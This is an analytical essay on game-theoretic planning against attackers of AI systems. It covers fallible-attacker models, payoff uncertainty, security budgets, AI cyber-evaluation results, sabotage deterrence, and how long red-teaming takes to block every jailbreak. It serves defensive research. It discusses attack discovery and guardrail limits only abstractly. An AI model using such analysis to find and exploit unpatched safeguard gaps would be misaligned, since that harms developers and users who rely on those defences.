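Quantal response is the most common way to model a fallible attacker. It assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. In its usual form, known as logit, the probability that the attacker strikes target *i* is:

*P*(*i*) = *e*^(*λU*ᵢ) / Σₖ *e*^(*λU*ₖ)

Here *U*ᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from target *i*, and the sum runs over all the targets. The rationality parameter *λ* measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. When *λ* is 0, the attacker is equally likely to choose any target. As *λ* grows, the attacker's behaviour approaches a best response. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones. When *λ* is 1, the attacker is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a given target as one worth 1 less, and about 20 times as likely to choose it as one worth 3 less.

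The size of *λ* depends on the units of the payoffs. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of 7.6 and of 4 to 16 from human experiments, for payoffs from 0 to 1. Payoffs in the two-target game run from 0 to 6, so the equivalent range is about 0.7 to 2.7.

In that game, always guarding the first target looks attractive if the attacker is careless. Against an attacker who picks at random, half the attacks fail and the other half cost 3, so the expected loss is 1.5 instead of the 2 that the two-thirds rule allows. But a rational attacker will strike the second target every time, which raises the loss to 3. The following table gives the defender's expected loss for these cases and some in between:

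| Time spent guarding the first target | Random attacker (*λ* = 0) | *λ* = 0.2 | *λ* = 1 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 1.86 | 2.28 | 2.55 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.86 | 3.00 |

Always guarding the first target beats the two-thirds rule only if *λ* is below about 0.23, well under the human estimates. When *λ* is 1, within the human range, the best plan is to guard the first target about 70% of the time. Compared with the two-thirds rule, this reduces the defender's loss by 0.03 if the defender is right about the attacker and increases it by 0.10 if the attacker is fully rational.

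The usual argument for equilibrium play is that its guarantee holds whether or not attackers are rational. In a zero-sum game, a mistake that lowers the attacker's payoff raises the defender's by the same amount.

A consistent bias gives the defender more to exploit than random mistakes do. Anchoring may be one such bias. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) describes it as a tendency to see probabilities as more equal than they are. Suppose the guard is at the first target 80% of the time, but the attacker's estimate is halfway between that and an even split, at 65%. Attacking the first target then seems worth 6 × 0.35, or 2.1, and attacking the second 3 × 0.65, or 1.95. The attacker chooses the first, which is really worth only 6 × 0.2, or 1.2.

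So the defender's loss falls from 2 to 1.2, a much larger reduction than under quantal response. But if the attacker saw the probabilities correctly, the defender would lose 2.4 with the same plan. Żychowski and Mańdziuk point out that researchers disagree about which model of human error is most accurate, and that defenders usually do not know which one describes their adversaries.

### People as attackers in security games

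Researchers have also recruited people to play the attacker. A participant typically sees several targets and picks one to attack. Each target has a reward for success, a penalty for getting caught and a probability that a guard is there. The researchers can compare defensive plans by how well the defender does on average.

James Pita and colleagues began in 2009 with plans that allowed for anchoring and for attackers who settle for a nearly optimal target. These did better against people than a plan designed for a perfect attacker. Rong Yang and colleagues then did better still with plans based on quantal response. In 2012 Pita's group responded with MATCH, a method that limits the damage from the attacker's mistakes instead of trying to predict them (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018, *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*). If the attacker gives up some amount by choosing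 a worse target, the defender may lose at most *β* times that amount, where the defender chooses *β* in advance. MATCH beat the quantal response plans even when Pita's group had a good deal of data for fitting *λ*.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, put the behavioural models back in front. Their study had 547 participants, who played 11,102 games. The new model kept the logit formula but replaced the expected payoff with a weighted sum:

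*w*₁ × (probability of a guard) + *w*₂ × (reward) + *w*₃ × (penalty)

A perfectly rational attacker would multiply the reward by the chance of success. The weighted sum instead assumes that people treat the guard, the reward and the penalty as separate considerations. It predicted people's choices more accurately, and plans based on it did significantly better than MATCH.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested security intelligence experts. The experts played more rationally than the online workers who made up most of the sample, but the behavioural plan still beat one designed for perfectly rational attackers. Its advantage over MATCH was smaller with the experts. This is some evidence that experts also make exploitable mistakes, although these experts were playing an unfamiliar game with little at stake.

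Even a model that predicts well can be wrong about why people choose as they do. De Nittis and Trovò describe a later set of repeated games in which participants avoided the most heavily guarded targets and attacked those with moderate to low protection. Yet the fitted weight on the probability that a target was guarded came out positive, as if guards attracted attackers. The researchers fixed this by letting the model distort probabilities as people seemed to. They also allowed for learning, because participants who succeeded at one target tended to choose a similar one next, and those who failed tended to avoid similar ones.

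Fitting such a model takes data. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) reports tests on Nguyen and colleagues' records, which cover 44 games in each setting, with 30 to 45 attacks per game. One method learned to predict attacks and then planned against its predictions. With only two games to learn from in the 24-target setting, it barely beat spreading the guards evenly. A second method adjusted its predictions according to how well the resulting plans protected the defender. It did better in almost every comparison, by as much as 33% in the 8-target setting, but did worse than the first method there when it had fewer than ten games to learn from. Predicting attacks more accurately does not always lead to a better defense, because some prediction errors don't change the plan.

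AI developers rarely have anything like 44 games with published payoffs, so they might look for a model that works across many settings. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2017) compared five behavioural models on ten earlier datasets, testing each model on games that had not been used to fit it. The best model combined quantal response with limited foresight. Its players respond imperfectly and assume that their opponents think fewer steps ahead than they do.

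Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 different two-player games for *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted people's choices more accurately than the leading theories did, so the theories were missing something systematic. Much of it was that people respond less well, and reason less well about the other player, when the game is harder to understand. A *λ* estimated from simple games is therefore likely to be too high for complicated ones. Attacking a chatbot with several layers of safeguards is presumably complicated, at least for a newcomer.

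### When the attacker's mistake hurts the defender

The guarantee behind the two-thirds rule relies on the game being zero-sum, which real security problems seldom are. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard and three targets that the attacker values equally but the defender does not. Guarding each target a third of the time keeps the attacker's best payoff as low as possible, but the plan that gives the defender the best worst case divides the guard's time 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. In a zero-sum game the two plans would be the same. When the game isn't zero-sum, a defender who wants a guarantee has to calculate it from the defender's own payoffs and ignore the attacker's.

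Ignoring the attacker may seem wasteful when the defender is confident about what a sensible attacker would do. Wu and colleagues show the danger with a deliberately extreme example. The attacker gets 1 from a good action and 0.9 from a slightly worse one, whatever the defender does. The defender's payoffs are:

| | Attacker takes the good action | Attacker takes the slightly worse action |
|---|---|---|
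| First plan | 0.9 | 100 |
| Second plan | 1.1 | −99 |

Against a rational attacker, the second plan is better by 0.2. The first plan is about as good if the attacker makes a mistake once in 1,000 times, and better if mistakes are more frequent. If *λ* is 7.6, the estimate for humans, the attacker would choose the worse action 32% of the time. The first plan would then be worth about 32 on average and the second about −31.

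An AI developer could make the same error by guarding only lightly against a catastrophic kind of misuse because no rational criminal would profit from it. A few people who misjudge their own interests, or have unusual ones, would be enough to cause a disaster.

In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) treat planning for a fallible attacker as insurance against this kind of misjudgement. In their non-zero-sum game, the defender places decoys in a simulated computer network and announces the probability of a decoy at each machine, but not the decoys' locations. They compare a standard Stackelberg plan, designed for a perfect attacker, with one designed for a quantal attacker.

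The standard plan tends to leave the attacker indifferent between several targets, and the usual method of calculating it assumes that an indifferent attacker will choose the target that is best for the defender. In the main 16-machine network, five targets tie in this way. The defender's predicted payoff is −76.92, but it falls to about −77.4 when simulated attackers spread themselves over all five. The shortfall was much larger when Rahman and colleagues scored the same flaws with an older severity system, because the tied targets then differed more in how much they mattered to the defender. In that version, the predicted payoff was about −63 and the simulated payoff was about −80.

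The quantal plan did better in all 144 comparisons across four versions of the network, even when the defender assumed the wrong *λ*. In the main network the gain was only 0.03 to 0.49 points, or less than 1%. Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175%, but these come from a separate analysis that rescaled the payoffs for every setting. Percentage gains have little meaning here because the zero point of the payoff scale is arbitrary.

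They then tested the quantal plan against 18 kinds of attacker, most of which did not follow the logit formula. In this network, the plan won against 12, roughly tied with 2, and lost to 4 by a small margin of at most 0.24 points. Those 4 usually or always attacked a single best target. All of the attackers were simulated, and the values of *λ* came from experiments on physical security, so it is unclear whether the plan would produce the same gains against human hackers.

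On a smaller network, the best plan against a perfectly rational attacker gave the defender −48.94, while the best plan against an attacker with a *λ* of 0.5 gave −51.19. The most dangerous attacker in that game is therefore moderately irrational, so planning for a perfectly rational one does not prepare the defender for the worst case.

### AI agents as players

AI attackers might come closer to best response than people do, which would make human estimates of *λ* a poor guide. Programs built for a single game already come closer. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, computed a strategy for a two-player form of poker so close to equilibrium that a lifetime of play would not be enough to show with statistical confidence that an opponent could beat it. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals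 over 120,000 hands of a more complicated form of poker.

General-purpose language models have a more uneven record. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* that GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in games that require coordination. When its partner alternated between two options, GPT-4 could predict the next move but did not act on the prediction. It did better when the researchers told it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its failures are weak evidence about current models.

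An automated attacker may not need to reason well, because it can try many attacks and keep the ones that work. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to attack a fixed copy of KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, without being especially good at Go. It had the second mover's advantage in a Stackelberg game, because it could search for a reply while the defence stayed fixed. The weakness had not been apparent from KataGo's superhuman results against ordinary opponents. Human players then learned the attack and used it to beat strong Go programs without a computer's help.

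## When the payoffs are guessed

Even an attacker who always chooses the best attack is hard to predict if the defender doesn't know what each attack is worth. An AI developer has to guess what a criminal would gain from a jailbreak, what the attempt would cost and how much harm would follow.

### How far a wrong guess moves the answer

The two-thirds rule in the guard example comes from valuing the first target at 6 and the second at 3. Suppose the second is really worth 5. It is open two thirds of the time, so the attacker strikes there and gains 3.33 on average. A defender who knew the true value would guard the first target only 6/11 of the time and lose 2.73. The same comparison for other values gives:

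| True value of the second target | Loss under the two-thirds rule | Loss under the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 2.73 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

A defender who underestimates the damage from an attack on the second target can lose more than the maximum of 2 calculated under the rule. Overestimating the damage is wasteful, but the loss never exceeds the calculated amount. A defender who cannot tolerate an unexpectedly large loss should therefore prefer estimates that are too high to ones that are too low.

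The two-thirds rule would still be the best plan if the targets were really worth 60 and 30, because it depends only on the ratio between the values. Similarly, a developer dividing a fixed team of testers between biology and hacking mainly needs to know how many times worse one harm is than the other. Deciding how large the team should be is harder, because the developer must estimate how large the harms are.

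Deterrence is more sensitive to wrong guesses. In Majumdar and Chavan's discovery race, the attacker gives up once *mμ*, the product of the discovery and repair rates, reaches a threshold *θ*. This threshold is proportional to the value of a breach to the attacker. A defender who estimates *θ* at 4 and sets *mμ* to exactly 4 expects no attacks. But if a breach is worth four times as much to the attacker as the defender thought, *θ* is 16 and the attacker succeeds half the time.

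More generally, if *θ* is *k* times the estimate, the attacker succeeds against this defender with probability 1 − 1/√*k*. Because *θ* combines three guesses, modest errors can multiply. If value and productivity are both twice their estimates and the cost of effort is half its estimate, *k* is 8 and the attacker succeeds 65% of the time.

A defender who aims for the lowest total cost, and accepts some attacks, is less exposed to this error. The following totals use the costs from Majumdar and Chavan's earlier budget example and add extra spending to expected losses. The defender chose all three plans in the belief that *θ* was 4:

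| Plan | Total if *θ* is 4 | Total if *θ* is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing extra | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Minimise the total | 3.03 | 4.67 |
| Deter as cheaply as possible | 3.43 | 5.74 |

When *θ* is 16, the lowest total any plan can achieve is 4.55. The plan that originally minimised the total is still within 3% of that, while the deterrence plan's total is 26% higher than the minimum. Neither plan would be acceptable for a catastrophic harm, since attackers succeed 67% of the time under the first and 50% under the second. A developer who needs deterrence has to add a margin for error to the deterrence plan.

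That margin may be hard to justify on cost alone. Majumdar and Chavan show that, with repair speed fixed, full deterrence is the cheapest policy only if each unit of discovery costs at most *L*/(2*θ*), where *L* is the defender's loss per unit of time. If *θ* turns out to be four times higher, the defender needs four times as much discovery, and the highest price it can justify for each unit falls to a quarter of what it was.

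### The 37% rule

The errors discussed so far are in the numbers put into the formula. The formula itself may also be wrong, and the best-known rule in security economics shows how much the result depends on the formula's shape.

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed a model of how much a company should spend on protecting its data. A breach would cost the company *L*, and the probability of a breach is *v*, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* lowers the probability to *S*(*z*, *v*). The company chooses *z* to maximise its net benefit:

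(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

The company should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of formulas for *S*, the best budget never exceeds 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss.

A simple case shows where this number comes from. Suppose every dollar cuts the remaining breach probability by the same percentage, so that *S* = *ve*^(−*kz*). The best budget is then ln(*kvL*)/*k*, or nothing if *kvL* is below 1. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *kvL*, and that fraction peaks at 1/*e*. For a company with an expected loss of $1 million, the results are:

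| Spending that halves the breach probability | Best budget |
|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $0 |
| $500,000 | $236,000 |
| $255,000 | $368,000 |
| $100,000 | $279,000 |
| $20,000 | $102,000 |

If protection is very cheap, the company doesn't need to spend much, and if it is very expensive, it isn't worth buying. The 37% figure is a ceiling, so a company that treated it as a target would usually overspend.

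In *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), Gordon and Loeb work through an example for a fictional manufacturer. Losing one of its databases would cost $100 million, and the database has a 60% chance of being breached. They assume that spending *z* million dollars divides that chance by (1 + *z*)², which makes $4 million the best budget in whole millions. Elsewhere in the same example they divide by 1 + *z* or by (1 + *z*)³. Applied to this database, those formulas would give budgets of $7 million and $3 million. All three budgets are far below the 37% ceiling of about $22 million, so the ceiling does not help to choose between them. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no set procedure for finding out how productive security spending is.

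The rule can also fail outright. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, kept all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions and found formulas for which the best budget is close to 50% of the expected loss. Dropping one technical condition, that the second derivative of *S* be continuous, raised the limit to nearly 100%. Intuitively, this is because some protection is a project that a company can finish. For example, replacing an old system might cost $950,000 and remove an expected loss of $1 million, with the risk falling in proportion to spending. The company should then pay for the whole project.

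Also in 2006, Kjell Hausken dropped the assumption of diminishing returns. If early spending achieves little and later spending achieves a lot, the best budget can jump from zero to a large sum once a system is vulnerable enough. Chatbot safeguards may sometimes work like this, since a filter that catches half the ways of phrasing a dangerous request may barely slow an attacker who can keep rephrasing.

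Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge independently found a condition under which the 37% rule holds. The breach probability must be log-convex in spending, meaning that each dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it. At the best budget *z*\*, the last dollar saves one dollar, so the slope of *S* is −1/*L*. Log-convexity then implies that ln(*v*/*S*) is at least *z*\*/(*LS*). If *t* = *S*/*v* is the share of the original risk that remains, then *z*\* is at most *vL* × *t* ln(1/*t*), and *t* ln(1/*t*) is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%. Willemson's formulas break the condition because the final dollars remove an increasing percentage of the remaining risk.

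Even with log-convexity, the rule can fail if the attacker reacts. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) models an attacker who can make repeated attempts. Each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, and the first success is worth *G*. Attacking is unprofitable only if *s* is at most 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*).

In one illustration, the attacker's gain and the defender's loss are both 10, each attempt costs 1, and the initial breach probability is 75%. Spending *z* divides that probability by 1 + *z*. Under Gordon and Loeb's method, the best budget is 1.74. Under Ebel and Mitra's formulas, the best budget against an attacker who can keep trying is 6.88, because it lowers the chance of success per attempt to 9.5% and deters the attacker altogether. That budget is 92% of the original expected loss of 7.5.

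The two models with a strategic attacker also give different estimates of how bad an error is. If attempts cost a quarter of what the defender assumed, a budget set just high enough to deter the attacker would let the attacker succeed 75% of the time in Ebel and Mitra's model and 50% of the time in the discovery race. Even a defender who had measured every payoff perfectly would have to find out which formula is closer to the truth.

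Another problem in applying the rule to AI misuse is deciding whose losses to count. Gordon and Loeb's original model counts only the company's own. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later version that adds other people's losses from a breach. If someone used a chatbot to help release a pathogen, nearly all the harm would fall on people outside the company that developed it, so a spending ceiling based on that company's own expected loss would be much too low for society.

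### What defenders would need to know

Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, asked why security teams seem to make so little use of game theory. For each of six phrases, such as "intrusion detection system game", they took the top 20 Google Scholar results from 2017 to 2022 and the top 20 from a second search for the most cited work of any period. They found 147 papers and kept 80 after removing duplicates and papers outside their scope. These cover intrusion detection, long campaigns by well-resourced attackers, defences that keep changing a system's configuration, and the sharing of threat information.

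Most of the models recommend an equilibrium strategy. To calculate one, the defender needs complete information about the game, including the attacker's capabilities and preferences. Real defenders are often unsure who is attacking them, let alone what the attacker wants or can do. Collins and colleagues found that every approach gave at least partial guidance, but many did not give a team all it would need to deploy the solution. Models for tuning intrusion detection, for example, typically use one fixed set of parameters and include no method for updating them.

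Collins and colleagues recommend building models around information that defenders already have, such as noisy alerts and the standard severity scores for software flaws. This would make the inputs easier to obtain but not necessarily right. Rahman and colleagues' decoy results changed substantially when they switched to an older version of the severity scores. A severity score also describes the flaw itself, not how much exploiting it would be worth to a particular attacker.

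Collins and colleagues did not check the models in their survey against real outcomes, because they regard measuring the parameters as an unsolved problem. The survey therefore shows that defenders lack these inputs, but not how much using rough estimates would worsen their decisions.

### Types, ranges and data

A defender who does not know a payoff exactly can assign probabilities to its possible values. In a Bayesian game, the attacker belongs to one of several types, each with its own payoffs. The attacker knows its type, but the defender knows only how likely each type is.

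Suppose some attackers value the second target at 3 and others at 5, and the defender again loses whatever the attacker gains. If fewer than 6/11 of attackers (about 55%) value the second target at 5, the defender should keep guarding the first target two-thirds of the time. Above that share, the defender should guard the first target only 6/11 of the time. Revising the share from 50% to 60% therefore changes the best plan but has little effect on the expected loss. At 50%, the expected loss is 2.67 under the two-thirds plan and 2.73 under the 6/11 plan.

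The probabilities in this approach are themselves guesses. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of attacker types, because each type may respond differently to a plan. With 10 types and 8 targets, there are more than a billion possible combinations of responses, although good algorithms can rule out most of them without checking each one.

Worst-case planning needs only a range of values. If the second target is worth between 3 and 5, the defender can plan for 5 and lose no more than 2.73 on average. If the true value is 3, this plan loses 0.73 more than the two-thirds rule, which would lose 2. As a compromise, the defender can guard the first target about 61% of the time, which keeps the average loss within about 0.33 of the best possible for any value in the range.

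The method works well when the range is narrow. But Lohn's cost estimates for cyber operations vary so widely that a defender in the discovery race would need *mμ* to be a million times higher at one end of the range than at the other, and no budget could cover that.

A defender can instead try to learn the payoffs from data. Under quantal response, if 73 of 100 attacks hit one target and 27 hit another, the difference between the two payoffs multiplied by the rationality parameter *λ* is about 1. But the defender cannot use these counts to distinguish a small payoff difference with careful attackers from a large one with careless attackers. Even with 100 attacks, sampling error leaves a range of about 0.6 to 1.4 for the product. For a rare catastrophe, there may be no attacks to learn from.

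Experiments can supply some of the missing data. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) built a replica of a computer network, collected measurements and logs from it, and fitted a game model to them. Hammar then calculated defensive strategies in a simulation and tested them in the replica. This avoids waiting for real attackers, but someone has to build and maintain the replica. Such experiments can show which alerts an attack sets off, but not how much the attacker would gain if it succeeded.

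### Estimates that expire

The Gordon-Loeb model treats its parameters as constants. Later versions partly relax this assumption. For example, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) allows attacks to arrive in bursts. AI poses a different problem because it can change the cost of an attack between one budget and the next.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, without deliberately leaving a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6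 Sol, released in July, never did.

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The cost fell by a factor of about 2.6. If a defence had only just deterred attackers who used the older model, and their costs then fell by the same factor, they would succeed 37% of the time in the discovery race and 61% of the time in Ebel and Mitra's model.

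Neither $429 nor $168 is the price of breaking into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main differences between the test and a real attack. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them more internal access than the institute had intended. The test network, Zero Energy, was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The ratio between the two prices is probably more informative than either price, because both models faced the same conditions.

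Forecasts of the trend have also gone out of date. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes newer models that have since exceeded that trend. If *θ* grew at these rates, a defence meant to deter attackers for a year would need to start with *mμ* at 2.8 times the current threshold under the first estimate and 5.9 times under the second. Task length is not *θ*, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a margin could disappear.

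Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair flaws more cheaply. A developer would need to update its estimates of both sides' costs after each major model release, because an annual review would have missed the changes between April and December 2026.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some arguments depend on payoffs that nobody has been able to observe. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider how states would react if a rival came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. They argue that a rival that controlled such a system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Other states would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, which might deter anyone from starting one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction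 (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

A small game with invented payoffs shows how likely sabotage must be to work before the threat of it deters a race for superintelligence. A leading state decides whether to race, and a rival sees its choice and decides whether to sabotage the project. Sabotage works with probability *q*. The rival loses 100 if the project succeeds and 20 if it attempts sabotage, including any losses from retaliation, so it attempts sabotage if *q* is above 20%. The leader gains 100 if the project succeeds, loses 50 if sabotage stops it and gets 0 if it holds back. If the leader expects sabotage, it holds back only when 50*q* is greater than 100(1 − *q*), so *q* must be above two thirds.

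| Chance that sabotage works | What the leader does | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Races | Nothing |
| 20% to 67% | Races | Sabotages the project |
| Above 67% | Holds back | Nothing, because the threat is enough |

Only the last row shows deterrence. In the middle row, sabotage is worthwhile for the rival but not reliable enough to discourage the leader, so the conflict goes ahead. The guesses about costs matter just as much. If fear of retaliation raised the rival's cost from 20 to 80, the rival would strike only if *q* was above 80%, so with *q* at 75%, the prediction would change from deterrence to an unopposed race.

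A LessWrong essay, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, objects that MAIM doesn't settle into an equilibrium and makes miscalculation more likely. The first objection is overstated if it means that no equilibrium exists, because every finite game has at least one. Whether the peaceful outcome is an equilibrium depends on the payoffs. The objection about miscalculation is more convincing. If sabotage would work 80% of the time but the leader thinks it would work only 50% of the time, the leader will race and the rival will strike, an outcome both would have avoided with accurate beliefs.

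*Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares MAIM with an international agreement to restrict AI development, backed by force if necessary. Both assume that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. Wildeford doubts MAIM on practical grounds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In terms of the game, MAIM fails if *q* is too low, however much each side fears the other.

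Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make those threats stabilising. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists some of these measures, including clear escalation procedures, data centres built far from cities and more transparency about AI infrastructure. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks governments could choose not to threaten sabotage, but it doesn't establish that sabotage would be reliable enough to deter.

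The measures could even backfire if *q* is too low. Transparency should help both sides estimate *q*, and moving data centres away from cities should lower the rival's cost of sabotage by reducing deaths and the risk of retaliation. If *q* is 80%, a lower cost makes the threat more credible and strengthens deterrence. But if *q* is 50%, lowering the cost from 60 to 20 would lead the rival to attack a project it would otherwise have left alone, and the leader would still race.

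## Attacks that are not on the model's list, and who moves last

A game model can have every payoff right and still omit the attack that matters. A best response is only the best of the moves in the model's action set, so an equilibrium offers no protection against a move the modeller left out.

In the guard example, the two-thirds rule limits the average loss to 2. Suppose the defender has overlooked a third target worth 4. The guard never stands there, so an attacker who knows about it strikes it every time and gains 4. Changing how often the guard stands at each of the two listed targets cannot help, because an attack on the third always succeeds. If the defender had listed all three targets, the best plan would have guarded them 5/9, 1/9 and 1/3 of the time, for an average loss of 2.67.

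The attacker's moves against a chatbot are pieces of text, and nobody can list them all. Developers instead search for attacks that work and block each one they find. Whether they can ever finish depends on how many attacks there are, how difficult the hardest ones are to find, and whether new ones keep appearing.

### How long it takes to find every attack

Majumdar and Chavan's coverage theorem shows that testing and lasting repairs eventually block every attack on a finite list. It also gives an upper limit on how long this takes. Let *N* be the number of attacks on the list, and *ε* the minimum chance per round of finding any given attack that is still open.

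A given attack then survives *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − *ε*)^*t*, which is no more than *e*^(−*εt*). Adding this up over all the attacks, the chance that any of them survives is at most *N* × *e*^(−*εt*). To bring that chance down to *δ*, the developer needs at most this many rounds, rounded up:

ln(*N*/*δ*)/*ε*

With a million possible attacks, an *ε* of 0.001 and a *δ* of 0.01, the answer is about 18,400 rounds. Doubling the number of attacks adds only about 700 rounds, but halving *ε* doubles the total. The number of attacks therefore matters much less than how hard the most obscure one is to find.

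But a long list also makes it hard to keep *ε* high. If all million attacks are open and each has a 0.001 chance of discovery per round, testers must find 1,000 attacks per round on average. If they find only one attack per round, chosen at random from the whole list, *ε* is one in a million and the limit becomes 18.4 million rounds.

Blocking every attack takes far fewer rounds of testing when each repair blocks a whole family of similar attacks. Majumdar and Chavan model this with rounds that each test one attack at random. For a million attacks in 1,000 equal families, their formula gives an average of about 7,500 rounds if each repair blocks a whole family, and 14.4 million if it blocks only the attack that the testers found. If repairs sometimes fail to block the whole family, the process takes longer, but testers can still block everything as long as they keep getting new chances to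 find the remaining attacks.

Fixes that do not last are a more serious problem. Suppose testers find and fix each open attack with probability 0.001 per round, but updates to the system reopen each fixed attack with probability 0.0001. The share of open attacks then settles at one in eleven, or about 91,000 out of a million, however long testing continues. Majumdar and Chavan note that further training can disrupt a model's earlier safety training. They recommend keeping a growing collection of known attacks that every new version must block, along with harmless requests that it must still answer. This would catch reopened attacks, but only those in the collection.

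The theorem also counts an attack as discovered when someone has already used it to cause harm. That may be acceptable for petty fraud, where the developer can learn from early cases, but it is much less acceptable for a pathogen release, where the first case could be catastrophic.

Majumdar and Chavan prove that the developer eventually blocks every attack up to any fixed conversation length, even if the list of attacks keeps growing because the chatbot accepts longer conversations or gains new tools. But there may always be some newer attack that the developer has not yet blocked.

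For example, suppose ten new attacks become possible in each round, and each open attack has a 10% chance per round of being found and fixed. An attack then stays open for ten rounds on average, and the number of open attacks settles at around 100. Doubling that chance would still leave about 50 open. An attacker needs only one, so a developer in this position should care much more about how many attacks are open today and how hard they are to find than about the fact that each will eventually be fixed.

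### Why a fixed filter cannot be perfect

Vassilev (2025) argues more pessimistically in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every prompt a developer wants to prohibit. The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

The proof concerns the claim that no program of *n* bits or fewer can output a particular prohibited prompt. Only finitely many programs are that short, but there are infinitely many prohibited prompts, because anyone can lengthen a prompt without changing the request. The claim is therefore true of infinitely many prohibited prompts.

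Now suppose a checker could prove the claim for one of them. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one the checker accepted, and output the prompt in that proof. The program would consist of some fixed instructions plus the number *n*, which takes only about 20 bits to write when *n* is a million. If *n* is large enough, the program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove the claim, even where it is true.

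Vassilev's conclusion that some prohibited prompts will get past any policy does not follow from the proof. The unprovable claim is about the length of the shortest program that can produce the prompt, and blocking the prompt does not require knowing that length. A filter that refused every prompt would let no prohibited ones through, so any valid proof that filters must fail has to require them to let harmless prompts through.

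*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes this requirement. It deals with guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. A guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program, and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. The paper proves that no algorithm can be both for any non-trivial class of dangerous programs, because it would have to solve an undecidable problem. A finite blocklist cannot even be sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs.

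A developer can still have a sound guardrail by accepting that it will block some harmless programs. The simplest such guardrail allows a short list of approved programs and forbids everything else. Unlike a blocklist, it protects against attacks that nobody has thought of, but it makes the agent less useful. That loss of usefulness would probably be too great for a general-purpose chatbot, but it may be reasonable for an agent that only needs to do a few things.

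These results are consistent with the coverage theorem, which lets the developer keep changing the defence. Majumdar and Chavan give an example in which the defence blocks one more attack from an endless list in each round. The defence is incomplete after each round, but it eventually blocks every attack. Vassilev also recommends continual updates, and points out that the proof does not show how to construct a prompt that works.

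Every chatbot has a maximum input length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but it is enormous. Even 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can be arranged in about 10^4,699 ways. The coverage theorem technically applies to a list this long, but no tester could give each prompt a realistic chance of being found. Repairs would have to work on very large families of prompts.

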